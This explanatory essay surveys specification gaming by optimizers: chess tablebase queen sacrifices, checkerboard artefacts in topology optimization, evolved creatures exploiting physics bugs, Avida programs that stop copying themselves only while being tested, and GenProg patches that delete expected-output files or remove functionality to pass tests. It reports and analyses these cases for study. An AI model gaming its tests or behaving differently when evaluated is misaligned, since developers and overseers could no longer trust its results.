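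Syzygy tables also give the distance to zeroing (DTZ). Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. DTZ measures how quickly the winning side can reset that count or give checkmate. A player who always reduces DTZ keeps a won position won under this rule, but may not reach the quickest checkmate.

In *Dog & SYZYGY* (2025), a forum discussion that Folkert van Heusden started about his chess engine, a member posting as "syzygy" gave an extreme example. According to revoof, this is Ronald de Man, who wrote the Syzygy generator. White has a king, queen, bishop and knight against a lone king. A program that minimises DTZ tries to reach the next capture or pawn move, which resets the fifty-move count, as soon as possible. White has no pawns and nothing to capture, so the program will force Black to take the queen if that resets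 the count sooner than it can checkmate. White can still win with the bishop and knight, but almost any player would prefer to keep the queen.

In 2020, Nilsson described similar behaviour in his own engine in *Problem with Syzygy tablebase*. The engine sometimes gave up its queen when it had a queen and a rook against a lone king. In another position, it could have checkmated in two moves, but instead gave a rook check that forced White to take the rook, and won later by promoting a pawn.

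The search worked correctly here. DTZ exists to protect the win from the fifty-move rule, and losing the queen doesn't matter for that purpose. DTZ creates a loophole only when the programmer uses it to measure good play. The loophole is easy to miss if nobody watches the games. The forum member advised van Heusden, whose engine had several other faults, to look through some games and see whether the play made sense. Van Heusden replied that he barely knew how to play chess and checked his changes with automated tests. A test that counts only wins and losses would not detect the lost queen, because the engine still wins.

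One alternative is distance to mate, which *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) defines as the number of half-moves to checkmate when the winner takes the shortest route and the loser resists as long as possible. Distance to mate would have avoided Nilsson's problem, but the shortest route to checkmate may contain a stretch of more than fifty moves that lets the opponent claim a draw.

The usual fix combines the tablebase with an ordinary search. The engine first discards every move that would give up the win, then runs a shallow search on the remaining moves with its normal evaluation function. The horizon effect can return, so the engine may not find the quickest checkmate. But an evaluation function that counts pieces gives a much lower score to a line that loses the queen, so the engine usually avoids a sacrifice that the tablebase's complete search ranked best.

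## Structural optimizers that exploit errors in the simulation of stiffness

The computer models that engineers use to shape brackets and bridges only approximate how the material will behave, unlike a chess tablebase, whose model is exact because the rules fully define the game. In topology optimization, which Bendsøe and Kikuchi introduced in 1988, the engineer specifies a region of space, the loads and supports, and a fixed amount of material, and an algorithm computes where the material should go. It can open holes anywhere, so a solid block may become a frame of struts that nobody drew in advance.

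### How the algorithm places material

The finite element method divides the region into small elements, often squares, and calculates how far their corners, called nodes, move under the load. The usual objective is compliance, which measures how far the structure gives. Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, state the problem in its most popular form:

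minimise *f*(ρ) = *F*ᵀ *K*(ρ)⁻¹ *F*, where *K*(ρ) = Σ ρᵢᵖ *K*ᵢ

subject to Σ ρᵢ*v*ᵢ ≤ *V*\* and 0 < ρ_min ≤ ρᵢ ≤ 1

*F* lists the forces on the nodes, and *K* is the stiffness matrix of the whole structure, built from the element matrices *K*ᵢ. *K*⁻¹*F* gives the distance each node moves, so *f* is the sum of each force multiplied by the movement of its node. Element *i* has volume *v*ᵢ and density ρᵢ, which is 1 if the element is solid and close to 0 if it is empty. *V*\* is the volume of material allowed. The lower limit ρ_min keeps the equations solvable.

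The exponent *p* discourages in-between densities, which are hard to manufacture. With the common choice *p* = 3, a half-dense element uses half the material of a solid one but has only an eighth of its stiffness.

*A 99 Line Topology Optimization Code* (Sigmund, 2000) fits the whole method into 99 lines of MATLAB, so an engineer can read the objective, the model and the search in one sitting. The program starts with the material spread evenly and calculates how the nodes move. It then works out each element's sensitivity, meaning how much the compliance would change with a little more material there, and shifts material to where it helps most. It repeats this until the densities almost stop changing.

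### Squares that touch only at their corners

Early designs often contained patches where solid and empty elements alternated like the squares of a checkerboard. The patches were visible in pictures of the results, but according to Sigmund and Petersson, researchers once mistook them for some sort of optimal microstructure.

The belief had some basis, because replacing one large hole with many small ones generally makes a structure stiffer for the same amount of material. In theory, the best design therefore often has infinitely fine holes, which is why Bendsøe and Kikuchi's original method used perforated materials. Researchers probably expected to see something close to a fine pattern of solid and void.

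Díaz and Sigmund (1995), in *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, tested the idea by comparing the computed stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material. They concluded that the checkerboard's stiffness was an artefact of the calculation. Jog and Haber reached a similar conclusion in 1996 with a more general theory.

The cause is the simplest square element, which has a node at each corner. The program calculates movement only at the nodes and interpolates the rest. Two solid squares that touch at a corner share a node, so the model passes force from one to the other as if they were firmly joined.

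Suppose someone stretches a large checkerboard sheet. Each inner node is shared by two diagonally opposite solid squares, which pull on it equally hard in opposite directions. The forces balance when every square, solid or empty, stretches by the same proportion as the whole sheet. Half the squares are solid and each resists fully, so the computed stiffness is half that of a solid sheet. In a real sheet, the solid squares would meet only at their corners, which have no width, so the sheet would come apart.

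| Half the material, arranged as | Stiffness relative to a solid sheet |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard, as computed with four-node elements | 1/2 |
| Evenly spread half-dense material, as computed with *p* = 3 | 1/8 |
| Best real material that is equally stiff in all directions | at most 1/4 |
| Real checkerboard | almost 0 |

The limit of a quarter is the Hashin–Shtrikman bound from the theory of composite materials. The checkerboard scores a half, so it looks twice as stiff as the best real material of this kind and four times as stiff as the evenly spread material that the program starts with. Engineers had added the penalty on in-between densities to get clean designs, but it also gave the false pattern its advantage over evenly spread material. Without the penalty (*p* = 1), both would score a half.

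This is a model error like Dantzig's vinegar entry, and the optimizer's curse explains why the search favored designs with this error. But the vinegar entry was a single wrong number that Dantzig could find by looking it up. Here, every entry in the stiffness matrix followed correctly from the chosen element, and the error appeared only when the elements were arranged in a particular way.

### Changing the elements, the sensitivities or the perimeter

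The most direct repair is to use a better model, with elements that have eight or nine nodes. These elements can deform in more ways, so they give a more realistic stiffness for corner contacts. Sigmund and Petersson report that such elements mostly prevent checkerboards in designs made of perforated material. With the density formula above, they work only if the penalty is mild, and in one of Díaz and Sigmund's examples *p* had to stay below 2.29. They also take much more computing time.

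Sigmund's filter, which he proposed in 1994 and based on image processing, leaves the elements alone and changes the sensitivities. The program replaces the sensitivity of element *k* with a weighted average over its neighbourhood:

(1 / (ρₖ Σ *H*ᵢ)) Σ *H*ᵢ ρᵢ ∂*f*/∂ρᵢ, where *H*ᵢ = *r*_min − dist(*k*, *i*)

Both sums run over the elements whose centres lie within a distance *r*_min of the centre of *k*. If *r*_min is 1.5 element widths, the element itself has a weight of 1.5, the four neighbours along its edges have 0.5 each, and the four diagonal neighbours have about 0.09 each. The element's own sensitivity makes up 39 per cent of the total weight. An empty element surrounded by useful solid ones therefore gets a strong sensitivity and starts to fill up, so the alternating pattern can't last.

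A larger radius also fixes a separate problem. When Sigmund and Petersson divided a standard test beam into 5,400 elements instead of 600, the algorithm returned a much more intricate design with thinner struts. Finer structures really are stiffer, so the struts were not an artefact, but the objective did not include ease of manufacture. A fixed filter radius sets a minimum strut width, however small the elements are.

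The filter needed little extra computing time and hardly any code, but at first it had no theory behind it. Sigmund and Petersson acknowledged this and warned that someone who relies on such rules "simply produces pictures that people want to see", without knowing which physical problem the pictures solve.

Perimeter control limits the total length of all edges between solid and empty material. A 20-by-20 block of elements has 760 such edges inside it if it is a checkerboard, but only 20 if one half is solid and the other empty. This method had better mathematical support, because mathematicians had proved that the optimization problem has a solution under such a limit. But engineers had to find a suitable limit by experiment, and one that was too tight could leave no solution.

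The perimeter limit also introduced an unintended bias. On a square grid, a diagonal edge becomes a staircase √2 times as long as the straight line, so the limit favours struts that run parallel to the grid.

Convergence proofs came later for the density filter, a close relative of Sigmund's filter that averages the densities instead of the sensitivities. Bourdin first proved that designs computed with it converge to a solution of the underlying problem as the elements shrink. Papadopoulos (2022) strengthened this result in *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem*, showing that every isolated optimum, including the best one, has a sequence of computed designs that approaches it without checkerboards. His proof doesn't cover Sigmund's original filter.

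Smoothing the final picture hides the checkerboard pattern but leaves the false stiffness in the calculation. Sigmund and Petersson advise against it and warn that many commercial programs do it automatically. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) notes a similar risk in methods that optimize the stiffness components of each element directly. These methods have no single density to plot, so the visualization may not show a checkerboard.

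### What the readable model contributed

This case is among the most favourable to transparent optimizers so far. The checkerboards had excellent compliance scores, so the problem couldn't be detected from the score. Díaz and Sigmund could find the cause because they had the element's interpolation formula to analyse. Their explanation and the filters apply to any load and any shape. An engineer with a filter doesn't need to list the bad patterns, whereas Dantzig capped bran and then had to deal with molasses. More than thirty years later, Mirzendehdel and Suresh (2026) still attribute checkerboards to overestimated stiffness and use a density filter in *STORX*, a program for teaching structural optimization.

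Sigmund's filter was already working a year before the published analysis justified it. Researchers could have foreseen the fault, because Johnson and Pitkäranta had studied a similar instability in simulations of slow, viscous flow in 1982, six years before topology optimization began. But researchers applied this mathematics to topology optimization only after they saw strange patterns in the optimized designs. Bendsøe and colleagues later borrowed a partial remedy from the 1982 work.

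### The same fault inside the elements

A newer method, multiresolution topology optimization, has the same fault in another form. It saves computing time by using large elements and dividing each into many small cells that can be solid or empty. Gupta, Langelaar and van Keulen (2018), in *QR-patterns*, studied designs in which the cells formed loose fragments that looked like QR codes. The breaks were inside elements, so the earlier explanation about shared corners does not apply. The model describes movement inside an element with a smooth polynomial, which can't represent two pieces moving apart across a gap, so it treats the gap as if it could carry load.

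In a beam of 20 by 10 elements with 16 cells each, the computed compliance was 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the value on a finer grid, so by the finer calculation the beam would deform nearly three million times as much as the optimizer had calculated. In tests on a single element, the model overestimated stiffness by a factor of about 10⁸. Evolved virtual creatures have exploited errors in physics engines in much the same way.

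The two familiar repairs, raising the polynomial degree and filtering, both helped less than before. Gupta and colleagues found that higher-degree polynomials could model wide gaps, but even degree 12 was inadequate for a gap a tenth of the element's height. Filtering sometimes made the problem worse. In one test, a filter radius of 3.6 cells narrowed a gap without closing it, and the narrower gap was harder to model. A radius of 5 cells closed the gap and removed most of the error.

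Gupta and colleagues then returned to the 20-by-10 beam, this time with 64 cells in each element and polynomials of degree 6. They chose a filter radius of 2.6 cells after trials on single elements, which took little computation, and the computed compliance came within about 2 per cent of the reference value. But filtering blurs the fine detail that people use the method to get, and they knew of no general theory for choosing the smallest safe radius. *Design and analysis adaptivity in multi‐resolution topology optimization* instead raises the polynomial degree locally, partly in response to signs of these patterns, so it doesn't have to rely on filtering.

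### An aerofoil with a bump for every flight condition

Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at MIT, had trouble because of his objective, so better elements would not have helped. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve a wing section he had designed for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. The optimizer could add waves of different lengths to the surface, and its objective was to minimise drag at one lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wing produces for its size and speed. Without constraints on thickness and edge angles, the wing became too thin to exist, and Drela needed several attempts to find suitable ones.

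Drela reports that, with the constraints in place, the drag at that condition fell by 13 per cent, although the two values he prints differ by 16 per cent. At other conditions the new wing was worse than the old one. On a wing like this, the smooth airflow near the surface separates, turns turbulent and reattaches further back, which causes drag. The optimizer had raised a small bump exactly where the flow reattached, but at a different lift coefficient the flow reattaches somewhere else and the bump does harm.

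Drela then asked for low average drag over more conditions.

| Lift coefficients in the objective | Free shape parameters | Bumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | 2 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 | 90 | 6 |

The bumps became less harmful as Drela added conditions, but the surface did not become smooth. Each bump was well placed for one of the listed conditions, and drag rose between those conditions. Drela wrote that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen the six-bump design, though it made perfect sense in retrospect. He could see from the computed airflow how each bump worked. He blamed the way he had posed the problem, since the optimizer had solved it correctly.

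A second wing section, designed for speeds near that of sound, showed the same pattern. Optimizing it at Mach 0.74 cut the drag coefficient by 37 per cent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, but increased drag considerably at lower speeds. When optimized for four Mach numbers together, the section still had four slight bumps, but Drela considered it an attractive improvement on the original apart from a few features, such as a rather thin trailing edge.

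Drela proposed a general rule that the number of flight conditions should grow in proportion to the number of shape parameters. He argued that with enough conditions, the bumps would merge into a smooth surface. He did not test this fully, and it would take a lot of computation because every extra condition needs its own flow calculation. Limiting the curvature takes less computation but may exclude the best shapes, and nobody knows the right limit in advance. Drela concluded that aerofoil design with an optimizer is still trial and error, with the designer now revising the problem statement instead of the wing.

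## Evolved creatures and designs that exploit fitness functions and physics simulators

Drela's optimizer adjusted one wing section at a time, whereas evolutionary search works on a population of candidates. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, describe the usual steps. The program scores a random first generation and selects parents, favouring high scores. It makes offspring by combining the descriptions of two parents and changing a few details at random. These offspring become the next generation, and the cycle repeats until the program finds a good enough candidate or reaches a set number of generations. The search needs only a score for each candidate, so researchers can use it on almost anything a computer can score, including whole bodies and computer programs.

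In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims used this method to breed virtual creatures made of blocks. A typical generation had 300 creatures, of which the best fifth survived, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations. The computer tested more than 20,000 creatures in 100 generations, and Sims inspected the most successful ones at the end. Like most of the researchers whose cases follow, he could read the fitness function, the simulator and the breeding procedure. The evolved products varied more, as some contained neural networks while others were lists of measurements or programs made of plain instructions.

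### A collection of first-hand accounts

Most of these cases come from Lehman and colleagues, who asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in the field. Everyone behind the 32 anecdotes they chose became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand. The co-authors include Sims and the other six researchers whose cases this section covers in most detail.

According to Lehman and colleagues, such stories rarely appear in scientific papers because researchers fix the problem and report only the final, successful experiment. Reviewers often object to anything else. When the stories were later collected, some contributors were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and their original papers often leave out the details needed to check their accounts.

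### Gaps in the objective

Sims wanted creatures that could walk or crawl, so he measured each creature's average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The first runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

A rough calculation shows why this worked. A creature that crawls at 0.5 metres per second scores 0.5, its average speed over the ten-second test. When a rigid tower of height *h* topples, its centre moves sideways by about *h*/2, so its average speed is *h*/20. Any tower taller than 10 metres therefore beats the crawler, and a 20-metre tower scores twice as much. A longer test would have helped, because a tower falls only once. In a one-minute test, a tower would have to be taller than 60 metres to beat the same crawler.

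Sims chose a better fix, which was to run the simulation without friction or muscle forces before each test until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. A creature that had already fallen had no height left to turn into speed. This worked for bodies of any shape, so Sims didn't need to list the shapes he wanted to exclude. He took a similar precaution with swimming, giving more weight to speeds late in the test so that one big push at the start would not score well.

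The creatures' brains were networks of simple functions such as sums, comparisons and oscillators. Sims admitted that it could be difficult to tell how a particular brain worked. This loophole was still easy to see, because a tower could fall over without using a brain and anyone watching could see what had happened. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) links to a video of outtakes that show the creatures' unexpected ways of cheating.

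*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) describes a method for evolving similar creatures together with the neural networks that control them. Lehman and colleagues report that Krčah also tried to breed creatures that jumped. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that rose about 7 cm off the ground. But some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving.

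Krčah then measured how far the block that had started nearest the ground rose during the test. A static tower scores nothing on this measure. In the new results, some creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as much as before. When he watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. Instead of jumping, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

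The table compares the two tests. The jumper's height and jump come from Krčah's results, and the other measurements are invented.

| Creature | First test: highest centre of gravity | Second test: highest point of the block that started lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, rises 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm |
| Static tower, 100 cm tall | 50 cm | 0 cm |
| Top-heavy pole, 70 cm tall | 60 cm | 65 cm |

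Both tests reward jumping, but each gives a higher score to something else. The second test stopped rewarding towers, whose lowest block never moves, but it relied on the lowest block rising only when the whole creature did. Sims's settling period would probably have toppled the pole before scoring began, but it would not have affected a tower wide enough to stand by itself.

The scores alone would have misled Krčah, since a successful experiment could also have produced a tenfold improvement. The creature's neural network was hard to read, but anyone who watched its body for a few seconds could see how it got its score.

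One evolved lens system included a lens more than 20 metres thick. A lens design is a list of curvatures, thicknesses, materials and distances, so an optical engineer who read the list would have seen the problem immediately. In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007) took their task from a friendly competition at a 1990 lens design conference, where experts had submitted designs then believed to be the best possible. Evolution found a significantly better design and appeared to rediscover one of the experts' designs.

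Gagné and colleagues entered this work in a contest for computer-made results that rival human ones. The better design seems to be the one with the enormous lens, because Lehman and colleagues describe the same benchmark and cite the research behind the entry. If so, the design fairly won a competition about image quality, although nobody could have built it.

Marc Schoenauer had a similar experience in geology. He used evolution to infer underground structure from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard measure from the field as the fitness function. The search returned layouts with very high scores, and the experimenters were delighted until an expert looked at the layouts. They were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that no one with experience of seismic data would have accepted. The layouts were easy to read as pictures, but only someone who knew what the ground normally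 looks like could tell they were wrong.

### Errors in the simulated physics

Sims also bred creatures that swam, and here his simulator caused the trouble. It first calculated motion with the Euler method, which assumes that everything keeps its current speed and acceleration for a short time step, then recalculates both. This is slightly wrong whenever the forces change, and the error can add energy. Take a weight that bounces on a frictionless spring with angular frequency ω. Its energy should stay constant, but each Euler step of length Δt multiplies it by

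1 + ω²Δt²

In a simulation with time steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy every second. If it bounces ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold every second.

The creatures also benefited from errors in the physics simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that the Euler method worked well for ordinary movement, but some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, which let them shoot through the water at unrealistic speeds. In the jumping experiments, the error was in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, the error launched it into the air.

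The simulator in Sims's published work uses a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak, even one caused by rounding. He thought this was an amusing way to debug a simulator, but not necessarily the most practical. He could predict that the search would find errors in his physics, but he still had to watch the creatures to learn which ones.

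Later researchers often used physics software written by others. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes a re-creation of Sims's work on ordinary PCs and discusses the deficiencies of off-the-shelf physics engines. One such deficiency appeared in NERO, a 2005 video game in which robots evolve as people play. Players were supposed to put up walls so that the robots would evolve to walk around them. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that, because of a little-known bug in the game engine, carried them straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots evolved to go around.

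Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, some stiff, some flexible and some acting as muscles. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with few cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, the lowest of which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed these cells out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

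Suppose a cell moves downwards at 1 metre per second. It can sink 1 millimetre into the ground before the simulator detects the contact if the time step is one millisecond, and 10 millimetres if the step is ten milliseconds. If the simulated ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step gives the cell a hundred times as much spurious energy. These numbers are only illustrative, but this effect is how a robot could gain speed by having a smaller body.

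Both the body plans and the rule for choosing the time step were easy to read. The rule was a sensible way to save time as long as nothing selected robots for the errors it caused. Cheney's team increased the damping where robots touched the ground, raised the minimum number of cells, and adjusted the calculation of the time step. The system later produced robots that crawled like inchworms or galloped somewhat like horses.

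### A brake with too much force and atoms at one point

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to write software for braking aircraft as they land. An aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how hard to brake the drums. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes the system in detail. A program received penalties if the aircraft stopped too late, the force in the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons, the pilot experienced more than 2.8 g, or the force on the hook was too great for the aircraft. A perfect program would have a total penalty of zero.

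The evolved programs were formulas for the brake pressure. They always used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and in some runs they also used functions such as sines or "if" statements. Every part had a plain meaning, but Feldt allowed up to 19 levels of nesting, so a long formula could have been hard to follow.

Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected to wait many generations for a good program, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once and seemed to brake even heavy bombers very efficiently. He became suspicious and, after finding no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, checked the simulator. He found that when a force exceeded the largest number the computer could store, the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. A force of zero puts no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the program received a perfect score for braking that would have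 been disastrous.

For example, 16 bits can store whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the largest gives 0, much as a car's mileage counter rolls over. Suppose the simulator stored forces this way, in units of 10 newtons.

| True force in the cable | Number to store | Number stored | Force used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kN | 30,000 | 30,000 | 300 kN (allowed) |
| 500 kN | 50,000 | 50,000 | 500 kN (over the limit) |
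| 655.36 kN | 65,536 | 0 | 0 kN (perfect) |
| 700 kN | 70,000 | 4,464 | 44.64 kN (allowed) |

A program is penalized for braking slightly too hard but not for braking far too hard. Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers that grow too large normally become infinite rather than rolling over, so Feldt's simulator may have gone wrong in a slightly different way. Lehman and colleagues also place the brake on an aircraft carrier, while Feldt describes a runway.

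Feldt came to see evolution as a useful way to explore a problem before writing the real software. In his published experiments, none of 400 evolved programs exceeded the limit on the cable, and he suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. This inference depends on the simulator being correct, because an overflow would also make the limit look easy to meet.

A suspiciously good result can be genuine. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on the problem of forwarding the right one of several signals, and it returned a solution with fewer rules than seemed possible. The experimenters expected to find a scoring error, so they tried every possible input, but the solution was correct every time. It made clever use of the order in which the software applied its rules. They could test every input because the problem was small, whereas Feldt could not have simulated every possible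 landing.

By contrast, the physicists whose search put all its carbon atoms at a single point got a result that was obviously wrong. Working with William Punch, they hoped to find something like buckyballs, which are hollow, ball-shaped molecules. Lehman and colleagues don't give the energy formula, but a simple one shows how this arrangement could score so well. If every pair of atoms within bonding distance lowers the energy by one unit, the best-known buckyball, which has 60 atoms and 90 bonds, has an energy of −90. With all 60 atoms at one point, all 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs count, and the energy is −1,770. Real atoms repel each other strongly when they get too close, but this formula has no term for that.

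The physicists changed their model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point. The next search again found arrangements with very low energy, but these broke another physical law. As with Dantzig's limits, fixing one error had led the search to exploit another, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Both the result, a list of atom positions, and the energy model were fully readable. The physicists had checked the model well for its usual purpose, which presumably involved only physically possible arrangements.

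### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

Some evolved solutions have depended on features that the experimenters had unknowingly built into a test. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve small neural networks that learned from experience which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks scored very well although they had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. The networks were simple enough that their structure provided the first clue. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

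Charles Ofria encountered a more persistent version of this problem in Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves, sometimes with random errors, or mutations. Avida rewards programs that perform certain calculations on input numbers by letting them run faster, so they make more copies. The programs that copy themselves fastest become more common, without anyone writing a fitness function to rank them.

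Ofria was studying how these programs evolve when mutations are frequent. A program could do well by performing rewarded tasks or by being robust, meaning that most of its mutated copies still worked. He wanted to study robustness separately, so he tried to stop programs from getting faster. After each mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted mutants that were faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population. Discover (2005) described this set-up in an article on Avida.

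At first the copying rates stayed constant, as Ofria intended, but then they began to rise again. According to Lehman and colleagues, it took him some time to realise that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved that detected those numbers and stopped copying themselves during the test, so the system put them back. In the normal environment, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

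Ofria's rule deleted every mutant that was faster in the test, so the only faster programs left to spread were those whose speed didn't show up there. Mutations kept producing new candidates until a few were faster only outside the test, so the programs didn't need to plan anything.

Ofria next gave the test random inputs from the same distribution as in the normal environment, so programs could no longer use their inputs to tell the two environments apart. This helped, but the copying rates still went up. The new programs used the random inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. If a program performs a task with probability *p*, it skips the task and passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*. In the normal environment, it still gets the reward with probability *p*. With *p* = ½, half the mutants survive the test, and about half of the survivors then copy themselves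 faster.

More testing would have made this harder without preventing it. If Ofria had repeated each test ten times and deleted any mutant that performed the task even once, only about one in a thousand mutants with *p* = ½ would have survived. But a mutant with *p* = 0.05 would have had a 60 per cent chance of surviving and would still have had a small advantage over its ancestors.

Ofria's programs were the closest to ordinary software of all the evolved products in this section. Each was a list of instructions with exact meanings, and Avida recorded every mutation, but the programs could still be baffling. The physicist Chris Adami, who had used Avida to breed programs that added numbers, told Discover that some of their methods were obvious but others seemed completely insane. In another experiment, programs had to compare two numbers bit by bit. The shortest solution Ofria could write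 took 19 lines. Solutions evolved in 23 of 50 runs, and all of them worked differently. Even a reader who knew every instruction would have had to work out what each program did, and to think of comparing its behaviour on the test's inputs with its behaviour on others.

Ofria finally solved the problem with a rule that did not rely on a separate test. While the experiment was running, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. A program could no longer survive by copying itself slowly in one environment and quickly in another.

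## Program search that passes the tests without solving the problem

Ofria used a test to keep unwanted programs out of his population, but in automated program repair, passing the tests is the whole objective. A developer supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug, and the repair tool searches for a change to the code that makes every test pass.

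GenProg, the best known of the early program repair tools, uses an evolutionary search. It copies the faulty program and makes random changes to the source code, such as deleting a statement or inserting a copy of one from elsewhere in the program. It then runs the tests on each variant, and variants that pass more tests get more offspring. The tests are ordinary code, and a programmer can read the resulting patch, often in a minute or two.

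### An empty list, missing files and a long sleep

Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include GenProg's creators Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, recount three occasions when GenProg got a perfect or near-perfect result without repairing anything. In the first, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. Such a test might look like this:

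```
1  output = run(program, input)
2  for i = 1 to length(output) - 1:
3      if output[i] > output[i + 1]:
4          return FAIL
5  return PASS
```

GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list. Line 2 allows this exploit because the loop has no items to go through, so line 3 never runs and the test reaches line 5. This is vacuous satisfaction again, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

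Whoever wrote the test presumably assumed that a sorting program returns the numbers it receives. A check that the output is as long as the input would reject the empty list but accept a list of zeros. If the test also required every number in the output to appear in the input, the program could still pass by repeating the smallest number. A complete test would check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

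In other experiments, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but they were still clearly broken when the researchers inspected them. One variant had deleted these files, which altered the test itself, whereas Ofria's programs had only reacted to theirs. The test counted a missing file as a perfect match, so all the other variants got perfect scores too.

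The last case involved a limit on processor time, meant to stop programs from running forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever instead. A sleeping program does no computation, so it never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped it.

Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got proper repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. Each of these exploits was obvious once someone looked at the program. The errors in GenProg's best-known results took longer to discover.

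### Fifty-five reported repairs, two of them correct

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in widely used software, including the interpreter for the programming language PHP and the image library libtiff. Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded the patches and reran the tests for *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the correct output for every input in the tests, and correct if it removes the bug. They also examined two related tools, AE and RSRepair, which replaces evolution with random search.

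| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

The drop from 55 to 18 came from tests that did not check the output. PHP's developers wrote their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched interpreter under test, so a bad patch could also break the script. GenProg checked only part of the script's exit code, and in that part a crash looks the same as success. Only 29 of the 196 reported PHP patches were plausible. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program had exited without reporting an error, but not that it had produced the right image, and 137 implausible patches passed. Together, the two projects account for all 304 implausible patches among the 414 reported for GenProg.

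Most of the plausible patches were also wrong, but for a different reason. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting a piece of code or making a function stop early. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so GenProg could pass every test by removing the feature. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, a safety check wrongly rejected some input, and the patches removed the check. This brought back an old security hole that could let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

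The fitness function did little to help the search find anything better. For most of the bugs, only one test failed initially. With *n* tests, the faulty program scored *n* − 1 and a plausible patch scored *n*, so no score in between could show that a variant was getting closer to a repair. Qi and colleagues note that evolution can then easily turn into random search, and RSRepair's developers had reported that random search found patches faster.

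Qi and colleagues wrote a tool called Kali, which can only remove functionality, to see how much GenProg's more complicated search had achieved. Kali can make an "if" condition always true or always false, make a function return early, or delete a statement. It tries these changes in order on up to 500 suspicious statements and accepts a patch if all the tests pass. On the same 105 bugs, it found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, which was at least as good as the other tools. Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for repairing software, but they suggest that developers could use its patches to locate a bug, since a deletion that makes a test pass often points to the faulty lines.

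Qi and colleagues also corrected the scripts, added tests that the wrong patches failed, and repeated every run that had produced a wrong patch. GenProg returned 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of which passed the tests but were wrong. After two more tests were added, it returned nothing, whereas Dantzig's limits on bran had led to molasses. An empty result is still much more useful to a developer than a patch that reopens a security hole. GenProg probably found nothing because it could rarely construct a correct patch. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg's contained correct patches for only 3 of those 20.

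Long and Rinard, two of the four authors, were developing competing repair tools at the time, so they had an interest in the outcome. But they published a test for each wrong patch they analysed, so anyone could confirm the fault. They may even have been generous about the benchmark, because they found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did.

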